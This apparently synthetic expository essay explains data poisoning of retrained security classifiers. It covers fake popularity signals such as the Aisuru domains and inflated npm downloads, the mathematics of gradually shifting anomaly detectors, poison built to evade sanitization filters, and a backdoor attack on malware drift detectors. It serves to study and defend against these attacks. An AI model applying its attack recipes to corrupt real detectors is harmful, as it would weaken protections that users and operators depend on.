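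Nobody outside the botnet knows whether its operators wanted the rank. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, thought that they were generating huge numbers of requests "maybe to influence the ranking but also to attack our DNS service". Infected devices looking up their controllers would also raise the rank, but those lookups alone seem unlikely to put a domain above Google, because devices reuse each answer for a while. A deliberate flood of requests fits better, but it could have been meant only to attack the resolver. A model that treats popular domains as benign would misclassify the botnet's domain whatever the operators intended.

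People also disagreed about what the ranking was supposed to measure. Prince called it a fairly simplistic count of queries to Cloudflare's resolver. Alex Greenland, who runs the anti-phishing company Epi, objected that Cloudflare had presented it as a measure of real human use that excluded automated traffic, and called the episode a failure. Greenland wanted two rankings, one for trust and human use and another for raw query volume. Renee Burton of Infoblox was more sympathetic, pointing out that many people had wrongly concluded that infected devices now outnumbered ordinary ones, and that caching, time-to-live values and other technical choices make any DNS-based ranking hard to normalise.

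A ranking could count the distinct networks that query a domain instead of total queries, which would stop one machine from inflating a domain's rank by repeating queries. This would help less against the Aisuru botnet, whose devices are on many home connections. Nearly 52% of the queries for its top domains came from the United States, where much of the botnet runs on the networks of large internet providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. Much of this traffic would therefore reach a resolver from the same networks as queries from real households.

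Cloudflare first hid part of each Aisuru domain's name and added a warning that the list could include domains with "emerging malicious behavior". It then appeared to remove the domains from the web version. But when KrebsOnSecurity downloaded the spreadsheet of the top 200, an Aisuru domain was still in first place. The download matters more than the web version for retraining, because an automated system that collects benign examples will read the file, not the web page with the warning.

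Prince promised a smarter ranking and said that, in the meantime, Cloudflare would redact any site it classified as malware. This is a reasonable emergency measure, but a popularity list is useful as evidence partly because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of a domain. Once Cloudflare redacts these sites, anyone who trains on the list also inherits some of Cloudflare's classifications, including its mistakes.

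Whether a system would have learned to treat the Aisuru domains as benign depends on its operator's rules. A system with the same rules as Notos would have learned that a botnet's control domain was benign if it had used Cloudflare's list that week, despite direct evidence from infected machines. A week of popularity would not have met the longer minimum periods in MANTIS and in Galloway and colleagues' reference model.

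The Aisuru domains would most likely have reached other systems through Tranco, because Cloudflare's ranking is one of its five sources. Greenland warned of "serious knock-on effects" and noted that browsers, DNS resolvers and safe-browsing services use such rankings to judge trust. Tranco's averaging would have weakened the effect, though the domains might still have ranked in the top million. The KrebsOnSecurity report doesn't identify any system that trained on the Aisuru domains or let one through because of its rank.

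### Fake downloads on npm

Attackers also fake popularity outside DNS. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (September 2026), a newsletter from a company that sells reputation data, summarised an investigation by the security firm JFrog into npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. JFrog had spent six months tracking an operation that published two dozen packages disguised as mathematics and finance libraries. Together the packages had more than 370 million recorded downloads, almost none of them from real people. The operators had set up throwaway code repositories that did nothing except reinstall the packages repeatedly.

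The download counts mattered because developers often check them before trusting an unfamiliar package. One package from the same batch, indexed-btree, also took most of its name from the genuine package sorted-btree. It did nothing suspicious during installation, which many security tools monitor, and ran its malicious code only after the developer's own program called it. The operators took about €250,000 in cryptocurrency before the packages were removed.

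Another technique inflates download counts without a botnet or fake users. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who flood the registry with harmless versions of a package, knowing that mirrors, security scanners and analysis bots will automatically download each one. ReversingLabs quotes Tenable's figures for one malicious package, ambar-src, which passed 50,000 downloads in three days after its publishers had uploaded more than 700 versions, or roughly 70 downloads per version.

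Some of a package's downloads come from security scanners checking whether it is safe. A reputation system that used download counts as a feature would therefore treat other detectors' scans as a sign of safety, which resembles a feedback loop. DNS lookups have the same weakness in principle, because security companies also query new domains to examine them.

The npm cases clearly show that a trust signal was manipulated, but the signal's only known audience is people. Neither Tenable's report nor the account of JFrog's findings shows that a classifier trained on the inflated counts. If one did, the packages might have been labeled benign in its training data because they appeared popular.

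*Reputation Radar #12* also covers a campaign that needed no fake signals. Attackers placed instructions for installing password-stealing malware in shared pages and conversations on AI services, including Claude and ChatGPT, and hit nearly thirty organisations. The links led to the services' real domains, which reputation checks correctly treat as trustworthy. Retraining on better data wouldn't fix this, because one label for a whole domain can't be accurate for both the service and every page that users publish on it. Listing the domain as malicious would block everyone else who uses it.

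### The answers case by case

| Case | Did someone manipulate a signal? | Where did the signal go? | Was a later model shown to be worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotmail votes, 2010 | Alleged by Microsoft | Filter statistics and a staff decision to unblock; perhaps training | No |
| Hijacked webmail accounts, 2011 | Yes | Labels on mail and the treatment of sending addresses | No, though spamming addresses could last longer |
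| Gmail reports, 2017–18 | Yes, at least four times | Aimed at training; the amount that got in is unknown | No |
| Kaspersky's test, 2010 | Yes, by Kaspersky itself | Other vendors' verdicts | Only for the ten test files |
| Doctored antivirus files, reported in 2015 | Apparently, but by whom is disputed | Vendors' detections | Harmless files flagged, with no before-and-after test |
| Aisuru domains, 2025 | Yes, perhaps unintentionally | Cloudflare's ranking, a source for Tranco | No |
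| npm downloads, 2026 | Yes | Counts that developers consult | No |

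## How much poison does it take when a model retrains round after round?

The amount of poison needed depends mainly on how much history the operator keeps and what share of the new data comes from the attacker. No one has measured this in a live case, so the best estimates come from mathematics and laboratory tests on simpler detectors. In one such detector, an attacker who supplies all the new data can shift what counts as normal by the full width of the detector's tolerance, using about as many examples as the training set holds. If the attacker supplies only 5% of the new data, the shift never exceeds about a twentieth of that width, however long the attack lasts.

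Repeated retraining favours gradual attacks because each model sets the standard for judging the next batch of data. A system that leaves out unusual examples when it retrains will reject a large change made all at once. But it will accept a small change, and the next model will then treat that change as normal and accept a slightly larger one.

### Moving a running average

Suppose a mail provider uses a detector to monitor how many messages new senders send per day. The average is 500, based on 1,000 senders, and the detector accepts any value within 100 of it. Each accepted value moves the average a thousandth of the way toward that value, and rejected values don't change the average.

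An attacker wants to send 700 messages a day, which the detector would reject. But the detector accepts a sender with 600 messages, which moves the average from 500 to 500.1, so the next sender can send 600.1. After 1,000 of these senders, the average is 600 and the detector accepts 700 messages a day. The original detector would have rejected all of these senders except the first.

Kloft and Laskov analysed detectors of this kind, which several network intrusion systems have used, in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) and more fully in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). These detectors usually measure many features, so the average is a point in many dimensions, called the centre. The detector accepts anything within a fixed radius *r* of the centre. The attacker's best move is always to place the next point exactly *r* from the current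 centre, in the direction of the target.

If the detector keeps all its history and starts with *n* points, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first poison point moves the centre by about *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* points the centre has moved a distance

*D* = *r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

so the number of points needed to move it by *D* is

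*i* ≈ *n*(e^(*D*/*r*) − 1)

If the detector keeps a fixed window of *n* points, as the mail provider's did, every poison point moves the centre by the same *r*/*n*. The attacker then needs only

*i* = *nD*/*r*

With *n* = 1,000, the two formulas give:

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps all history | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*r* | 105 | 100 |
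| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with a fixed window "cannot be considered secure" if the attacker can supply unlimited data. Keeping all history means that long moves need far more poison points, but it hardly affects short moves, which may be enough. In their tests on real web traffic, no attack needed to move the centre by more than about 0.18*r*. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, a move of that size takes 197 poison points with all history and 180 with a fixed window. Keeping all history gives much more protection once the detector has run for a long time, because *n* is then far larger.

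### What the training window changes

A detector with a fixed window has to drop something whenever it accepts a new point. The formula above assumes the detector subtracts one point's worth of the current average, and dropping a random point gives the same result on average.

Dropping the oldest point is a more natural choice, but it can help the attacker because it removes honest points from before the attack, which limit how far the centre moves. Under the same assumptions, moving the centre by *r* would take about 693 poison points instead of 1,000.

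A detector could also drop whichever old point is closest to the new one, which keeps the remaining points varied. Kloft and Laskov expected this to be harder to attack and simulated it with 500 poison points against a window of 100 points. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. With two dimensions, the detector was about as hard to move as one that keeps all its history. With 100 dimensions, it was easier to move than the version that subtracts the average.

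A detector that keeps all its history adapts more slowly to concept drift (innocent changes in normal behaviour) the longer it runs. Suppose the change is small enough that the detector accepts all the new points. With 1,000 points of history, it needs another 9,000 before its average reflects 90% of the change. With a million points, it needs nine million. With a fixed window of 1,000, it needs about 2,300 however long it has been running.

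A larger window slows the attacker, but it slows honest adaptation by the same factor. With a window of 10,000, moving the centre by *r* takes 10,000 poison points, and adapting to an innocent change takes about 23,000 honest points. Window size alone can't solve the problem because the average responds to poison and honest points in the same way.

### When honest data pull the model back

A real system also receives honest data, which pull the centre back towards its starting point. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points. With a fixed window, each new point moves the centre forward by ν*r*/*n* on average and back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n*. The backward pull grows with distance while the forward push stays the same, so the centre stops where they are equal:

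*D*(max) = *r* × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053*r*. The limit is 0.25*r* with 20% of the data and *r* with 50%. An attack that needs to move the centre further than its limit should fail, even if it continues forever.

By the same limit, an attacker with a small share gains little from further rounds when the operator replaces the whole training set each time. An attacker with a 5% share moves the centre by 0.05*r* in the first round and never gets past 0.053*r*. An attacker with half the data moves it by 0.5*r* in the first round and eventually twice as far. These figures come from the loop-gain model's equation, with the gain equal to the attacker's share.

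Kloft and Laskov tested the limit with 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks of 20 types. The attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack type. For one type, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, as the formula predicted.

Supplying 5% of a busy site's traffic would be difficult, but an attacker's influence depends on their share of the data the model averages. The fake bank campaign in Google's phishing data supplied about 0.5% of all training pages but 49% of the phishing URLs. In a running-average detector, a 0.5% share would allow a shift of only 0.005*r*, while a 49% share would allow 0.96*r*. Google's classifier worked differently, but operators of any such system have reason to measure each source's share within each class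 as well as overall.

The limit depends on assuming that the honest data stay centred on the same place, which rules out drift, and that the detector accepts all of them. If the detector's centre moves far enough, some honest points fall outside the boundary and are discarded, which weakens the backward pull and speeds up the attack.

Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring false alarms and restoring a safe earlier model if the share of honest points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α. The centre can then move by at most

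*r* × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the data and a false-alarm limit of 1%, this comes to 0.063*r*, only slightly more than before. But the operator has to know which rejected points were honest, and may never learn this if the mail filter rejects messages outright.

Kloft and Laskov assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm, the training data and the model's current state. A real attacker would usually know less and so need more poison. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poison examples for three other types of anomaly detector and checks the estimates on standard test datasets. An operator could compare such estimates when choosing a detector.

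### A traffic detector poisoned week by week

The best-known experiments on gradual poisoning concern a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns were enough to describe most normal traffic on Abilene, a US research network. The detector subtracts the traffic that these patterns account for and raises an alarm if too much remains.

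An attacker poisons a PCA-based detector by sending varying amounts of extra traffic along the route that a later flood will take. PCA captures variation in traffic, so the next model includes some of this extra variation in its normal patterns. When the flood comes, those patterns account for more of it, and the remainder may be too small to trigger an alarm.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports tests of the detector on all 144 routes between Abilene's 12 sites. After training on a week of clean traffic, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods in the following week. After a week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker needed to know only how much traffic was entering the network at one point. With 20% extra traffic, the detector did little better at any threshold than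 random guessing.

An attacker can also spread the poisoning over several weeks. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), the attacker raised traffic by 5% a week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the attacker raised it by 15% a week, and the detector missed more than 70% of floods after three weeks.

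Earlier rounds of poisoning made later poison harder to detect. When the poison grew by 15% a week, the detector at first removed a relatively large share of it. After a month that share had fallen to about 5%, the same as for slower growth, even though there was much more poison to find. By then, the detector had learned to treat most of it as normal.

Gradual poisoning may save the attacker less traffic than these figures suggest. The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half of all floods after a single week. If weekly increases of 5% compound, traffic is about 16% above its original level by the third week. The main advantage of gradual poisoning is probably that traffic doesn't jump by a large amount in any single week.

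Rubinstein and colleagues also used simulated traffic for the tests over several weeks, because Abilene's real traffic changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector didn't work consistently even without an attack. The simulated weeks followed a stable pattern, which they considered an easy case for the detector. On real traffic, an operator would also have to tell poisoning apart from ordinary drift. The three-week figure is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't predict how long an attack on a live network would take.

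### How far ANTIDOTE restored performance

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a defence called ANTIDOTE, which keeps the basic design of the PCA detector but measures variation with the median absolute deviation instead of variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their own median, and extreme values affect it less than they affect variance.

The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 44, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. An attacker would have to control half of the values to change the median absolute deviation without limit. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using medians, so that a few extreme values can't raise it much.

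Without poisoning, the PCA detector and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well. Nelson reports that after a week of poisoning with 10% extra traffic, the tradeoff between detection and false alarms became much worse for the PCA detector but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE.

Over several weeks, ANTIDOTE did best against fast-growing poison. When the poison grew by 5% or 15% a week, the share of missed floods peaked after a few weeks and then declined. ANTIDOTE removed more and more of the poison, because one week's poison changed the model so little that the larger amounts in later weeks still looked abnormal. When the poison grew by only 1% or 2% a week, the share of missed floods kept rising slowly, though it seemed to level off eventually.

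ANTIDOTE therefore stopped most of the escalation but didn't completely prevent gradual poisoning. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the robust detector is resilient to poisoning and has a much lower false-positive rate than the original when both are poisoned. That conclusion is reasonable for the attacks they describe, which inject noise to distort PCA's patterns, but an attacker who designed poison for ANTIDOTE might do better.

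### Why the timing of the poison matters

When a model forgets old data, the same poison can have very different effects depending on when it arrives. Suppose a running-average detector starts with 1,000 points and then receives 1,000 honest points and 100 poison points, each placed as far out as the detector allows. The centre ends up this far from where it started:

| When the poison arrives | Fixed window | All history |
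|---|---|---|
| Before the honest points | 0.037*r* | 0.050*r* |
| Spread evenly among them | 0.063*r* | 0.049*r* |
| After them | 0.100*r* | 0.049*r* |

When a model retrains on a fixed window of data, an attacker who can send the poison last gets nearly three times the effect of one who sends it first, whereas the order hardly matters when the model retrains on all history. A short window therefore has a second drawback, because it helps attackers who know when they will need the error or when the operator will retrain.

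Most early research on poisoning assumed a fixed training set, where the timing of an attack across training rounds doesn't arise. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, began a systematic study of attacks on models that learn from a stream of data. They treat the attacker's choice of which examples to alter, and how, as an optimisation problem and propose three ways to solve it.

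Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can alter only the current example and knows neither future examples nor the distribution they come from. Using methods from control theory, which choose each action with its later effects in mind, they produced near-optimal attacks in experiments. Keeping future data secret is therefore a weak defence on its own.

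The attacker's success also depends on the learning task. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, examined four standard defences against a powerful attacker and worked out when each one allows rapid poisoning and when it resists. Against a weaker, more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was. One reason may be that, as with the running-average detector, harmful examples far from normal ones are easy to detect, and the attacker has to move the centre a long way.

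### When verdicts decide what enters training

The running-average detector, the PCA detector and ANTIDOTE all have feedback loops, although none trains on labels in the usual sense. Each learns only from data that its current version accepts, so acceptance works like a pseudo-label of "normal", and rejected data are discarded. A system like Google's phishing classifier also trains on the pages it rejects, labelling them as phishing, so wrong rejections can accumulate too.

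In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) altered malicious Windows files without breaking them, added them to the incoming data and retrained a decision-tree malware model once. They set the labels themselves instead of using the model's own verdicts, marking every altered file as benign in one version of the test and as malicious in another.

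With correct labels, the model's performance remained stable. With wrong labels, recall fell:

| Training data | Poison share | Recall | False positive rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| Lightly altered files, labelled benign | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| Heavily altered files, labelled benign | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

Much of the fall in recall from 94.7% to 86.0% may come from the higher threshold. The false positive rate also fell by more than two-thirds, and the chance that the model would rank a random malicious file above a random benign one stayed at about 99.2%. An operator might recover much of the lost recall by lowering the threshold again.

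Lightly altered files did the most damage once mislabelled, but they were also the least likely to be mislabelled. Dolejš and colleagues tested the altered files on a substitute for the defender's model. Of the malicious files this model had originally caught, 2.9% passed as benign after the light alterations and 50.8% after the heaviest ones. If an operator used a model's verdicts as labels, most lightly altered files that the model could already recognise would therefore enter training with the correct label. The few that got through might make the model more likely to mislabel similar files in the next round, but the experiment ran for only one round.

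## Can anomaly filtering remove the poison?

Anomaly filtering can remove crude poison, but an attacker who plans for the filter can often get enough through to do serious damage. The filter removes training examples that look unusual or seem to harm the model, and the model then trains on the rest. Filtering also removes some legitimate data, and it is least reliable when the model's own earlier verdicts determine what counts as normal.

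Google's phishing classifier used about ten million training samples. If 10,000 samples in a set of ten million were poisoned, a filter that caught 90% of the poison and wrongly removed 1% of the legitimate samples would remove 9,000 poisoned samples and 99,900 legitimate ones. Only about 8% of the removed samples would be poisoned, because legitimate samples outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1. Phishing detectors have the same base-rate problem.

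The filter has still cut the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.01%, but it has also removed 1% of the legitimate samples. Because it looks for unusual samples, the legitimate ones it removes will mostly be new or rare. This does more harm than losing a random 1%, which would hardly matter. Suppose that 1% of the legitimate samples come from kinds of site that appeared last month, and the filter removes 30% of those. They then make up about 30,000 of the 99,900 wrongly removed samples, while established kinds of site lose only 0.7% of theirs. The model is left with 30% fewer legitimate examples of the new kinds of site that retraining is supposed to teach it about.

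People could check the removed samples before the operator discards them. At 1,000 a day, that would take 109 days.

### Distance from the class centre

One common filter removes examples that lie far from the rest of their class. The operator averages the features of all the pages labelled phishing to find that class's centre, and does the same for the pages labelled harmless. The filter then removes any page that is further than a set cutoff from the centre of its labelled class. A page labelled harmless that has nearly every feature of phishing will probably lie far enough from the harmless centre to be removed.

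*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) combined this filter with a second one that measures distance only along the line joining the two centres. Differences in that direction matter most for telling the classes apart, but a filter that treats all directions equally can miss them among thousands of irrelevant features.

Trying a filter against known attacks can't establish that it will stop a new one, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on the damage from any attack. For a model θ, the limit is

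*U*(θ) = *L*(θ) + ε × *m*(θ)

where *L*(θ) is the model's average loss on clean data, ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and *m*(θ) is the largest loss the model could have on any example that would pass the filter. The worst an attacker can do to a given model is to put all the poison at the point where that loss is largest. If some model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data, no acceptable example costs it more than 0.2, and ε is 0.3, the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The operator searches for the model with the lowest limit. Training on the filtered data should then give a loss no higher than that, whatever the attacker adds.

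The guarantee is approximate and depends on several assumptions:

- There is enough clean data for the model's loss on it to predict the loss on new data.
- The filter removes little from the clean data that the model needs.
- The loss is convex, so an attacker can't trap the training process in a bad solution. This rules out most neural networks.
- The poison can't move the filter itself.

Calculating the limit also requires clean data, which an operator under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not to certify a system in use. The limit also covers only average loss, which can be low even if the system misclassifies every page of one small bank.

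The tests used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the true centres of both classes. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack tested raised the error rate above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated upper limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.

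Text was much harder to protect. On film reviews from IMDB, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even with the same kind of filter. The reviews had 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, compared with 784 for the digits. Most of the words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so an attacker can change an example in many ways without moving it far from the centre. A phishing classifier that uses words in URLs as features is probably more like the reviews than the digits.

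A real operator has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, poison of up to 5% still did little harm to the image classifiers. At 30%, the error rate reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs, because the poison had moved the centres and therefore the filter. An attacker is unlikely to supply 30% of a large training set, but one class can be much easier to flood, as with the fake bank pages in Google's phishing data.

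### Poison that looks normal

The same three researchers then tried to defeat filters of this kind. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. They judged an example by:

- its distance from the class centre
- its distance from the centre along the line between the two classes
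- how badly a model trained on all the data fitted it
- how much of it lay outside the data's main patterns of variation, as in the traffic detector based on principal component analysis
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

These filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but those attacks weren't designed to evade filters. Attacks designed to evade them were far more effective. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews.

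The new attacks succeeded partly because the poisoned examples were coordinated. If several of them lie close together, a filter that measures the distance to neighbours classes them as normal. Filters that use class centres are harder to distort with a few points, but an attacker who knows the cutoff can keep each example just inside it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) criticises these filters more generally for relying on poison being far from clean data, which a capable attacker can avoid.

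| Data | Data used to fit the filter | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clean | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Handwritten digits | Poisoned | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dog and fish photographs | Clean | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dog and fish photographs | Poisoned | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | Clean | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| IMDB reviews | Poisoned | 3% | 12% | 29% |
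| Enron emails | Poisoned | 3% | 3% | 24% |

The two IMDB results come from different attacks and cutoffs, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of fitting the filter to poisoned data.

Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, that assuming full knowledge isn't always realistic but is useful for testing a defence's worst-case performance. The attacks can be less effective when the attacker knows less. The filter based on how well a model fits each example still helped when the attacker guessed the defender's model wrongly. The attacks also had little effect on the handwritten digits.

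Two other findings matter for defence. Poisoned examples needn't have a high loss after training, so an operator can't find them all by looking for examples the finished model gets wrong. A stronger penalty on large weights, which limits how much any single example can change the model, sometimes made the model more vulnerable to the poisoned examples as a group.

### Testing what each example does to accuracy

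An operator can measure how training on an example affects the model, rather than how unusual the example looks. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated two poisoning attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes, then proposed a defense that filters examples this way, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI).

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Before some smoothing, the score is

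*s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter combines the scores of a message's most telling words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrained SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. In their dictionary attack, the spammer sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 10 of the spam and 90 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.10, but rises to about 0.55 after the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing it. The same happens to thousands of other words, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam.

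The researchers tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, using training sets of 10,000 messages. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages (101) and used common words from Usenet discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would have been better off without the filter.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were very long. When attack mail made up 2% of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length might have stopped this version, though Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

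All the attack messages were spam, and the experiment always labelled them as spam. The damage came from what the messages contained, so correct labels don't rule out poisoning.

In the focused attack, the spammer wants to block one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the message is likely to include. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages with a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, 60% of the targets changed classification. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

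RONI tests each candidate message before it enters the training set:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail for training and 50 more for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new random samples until there are five results, and average them.
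5. Reject the candidate if the average damage exceeds a cutoff.

The small training sample makes the test sensitive. One message among 20 can visibly change a filter, whereas one among ten million can't.

RONI identified every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Each type of dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 such errors. Any cutoff between those numbers would have separated the two groups perfectly.

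That is a wide gap, but the experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary. With no false alarms in 120 trials, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which would discard about 250,000 out of ten million legitimate samples. Their harmless comparison messages were all spam, so the result doesn't establish how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

RONI couldn't distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because a focused message damages the classification of one future email, and the 50 test messages may include nothing like that email. Dictionary messages are easier to detect because they damage the classification of mail in general, which shows up in almost any test sample. Someone trying to get a single bakery's website blocked would benefit from the same gap in the test sample as the sender of a focused message. An operator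 could add important sites to the sample, but would have to guess which ones an attacker might choose.

RONI tests candidate examples one at a time, so it may also miss poison that is harmful only in large amounts. If each of 1,000 examples does a tenth of the damage needed for rejection, all of them can pass.

Nelson and colleagues tried another defence that kept the attack messages but recalculated the score cutoffs after training. They reasoned that the dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so new cutoffs might still separate them. The adjusted filter never classified legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, it marked almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort most of it themselves.

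### Sending unusual samples to analysts

A drift detector flags samples that differ from the training data, because the classifier may be unreliable on them. The operator can send these samples to analysts instead of deleting them, so unusual legitimate data can still reach the training set with a checked label. Analysts' time then limits how much the filter can catch.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested two such detectors alongside a neural network that classified files as malware or benign:

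- CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. CADE compares a new file's distance from each class centre with the typical distance for that class, and gives the file a high drift score if it is unusual for every class.
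- Transcendent, the quarantine system described in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, calculates what share of a class's training files are at least as unusual as the new one. If the classifier calls a file benign, but only 2% of benign training files are that unusual, its credibility is 0.02. If the corresponding share for malware is 10%, its confidence is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Transcendent multiplies the two, and a low result (here 0.018) sends the file to an analyst.

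Yang and colleagues used two datasets, Bodmas for Windows files and Androzoo for Android apps. For Bodmas, the initial training set had 4,741 malicious and 17,565 benign files dated up to September 2019, and the new data came from November 2019. For Androzoo, the initial training set had 4,542 malicious and 40,947 benign apps from 2019, and the new data came from February 2020. In most experiments, analysts inspected the 500 samples with the most drift. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and it was not among those 500.

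The poisoning attack was a backdoor. The attacker added a pattern to benign files, which entered the training set correctly labeled "benign". The classifier could then learn to associate the pattern with benign files and let through malware that carried it. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and used it to build substitute models for planning the attack. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

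When the attack faced only the classifier, between 87% and almost 100% of the malware passed as benign across the amounts of poison tested. Adding more poison either helped the attack slightly or made little difference.

More poison could make the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together. The autoencoder has to keep enough information about each file to reconstruct it, so it can't map all the poisoned files to the same place. As the area around the benign centre fills up, it moves files with the attacker's pattern further out, where the drift detector is more likely to flag them. In one Bodmas experiment with a small autoencoder, increasing the poison from 100 files to 1,000 doubled the average distance between files with the attacker's pattern and the benign centre, from 1.15 to 2.33.

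An operator shouldn't count on this effect, because with a larger autoencoder the same increase in poison slightly reduced the distance, from 0.63 to 0.59. A more dependable advantage may be that the classifier and detector learned different features, so a change that fooled one could make the malware easier for the other to detect. In separate evasion tests on Bodmas, Transcendent gave much less protection when it used the classifier's internal features than when it used an autoencoder's.

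Yang and colleagues assumed that people checked every sample entering the training set and labeled it correctly. They poisoned every added sample to isolate the effect of the attack, and retrained only once. A system that labels its own data violates the first assumption. Malware that gets past both the classifier and the analysts would enter the next training set as "benign", and the experiments don't measure what would happen next.

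The inspection budget of 500 files was also generous, at about 8% of the new Bodmas data and 12% of the new Androzoo data. Inspecting 8% of the new pages at the scale of Google's classifier would mean checking nearly 9,000 a day.

### When the filter learns from earlier verdicts

An anomaly filter needs examples of normal data. When a system retrains on its own outputs, some of those examples have labels from earlier models. If those labels are wrong, the filter can keep mislabeled data and remove corrections as anomalies.

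Suppose the credit union's login page is on Google's blocklist because its hostname contains the word "signin". Almost every other page with that word is on the list too, so a filter based on class centres will probably treat the page as a typical phishing example and keep it. If a reviewer then corrects the label, the filter may discard the example as an anomaly, because almost no pages labelled harmless have "signin" in their hostnames.

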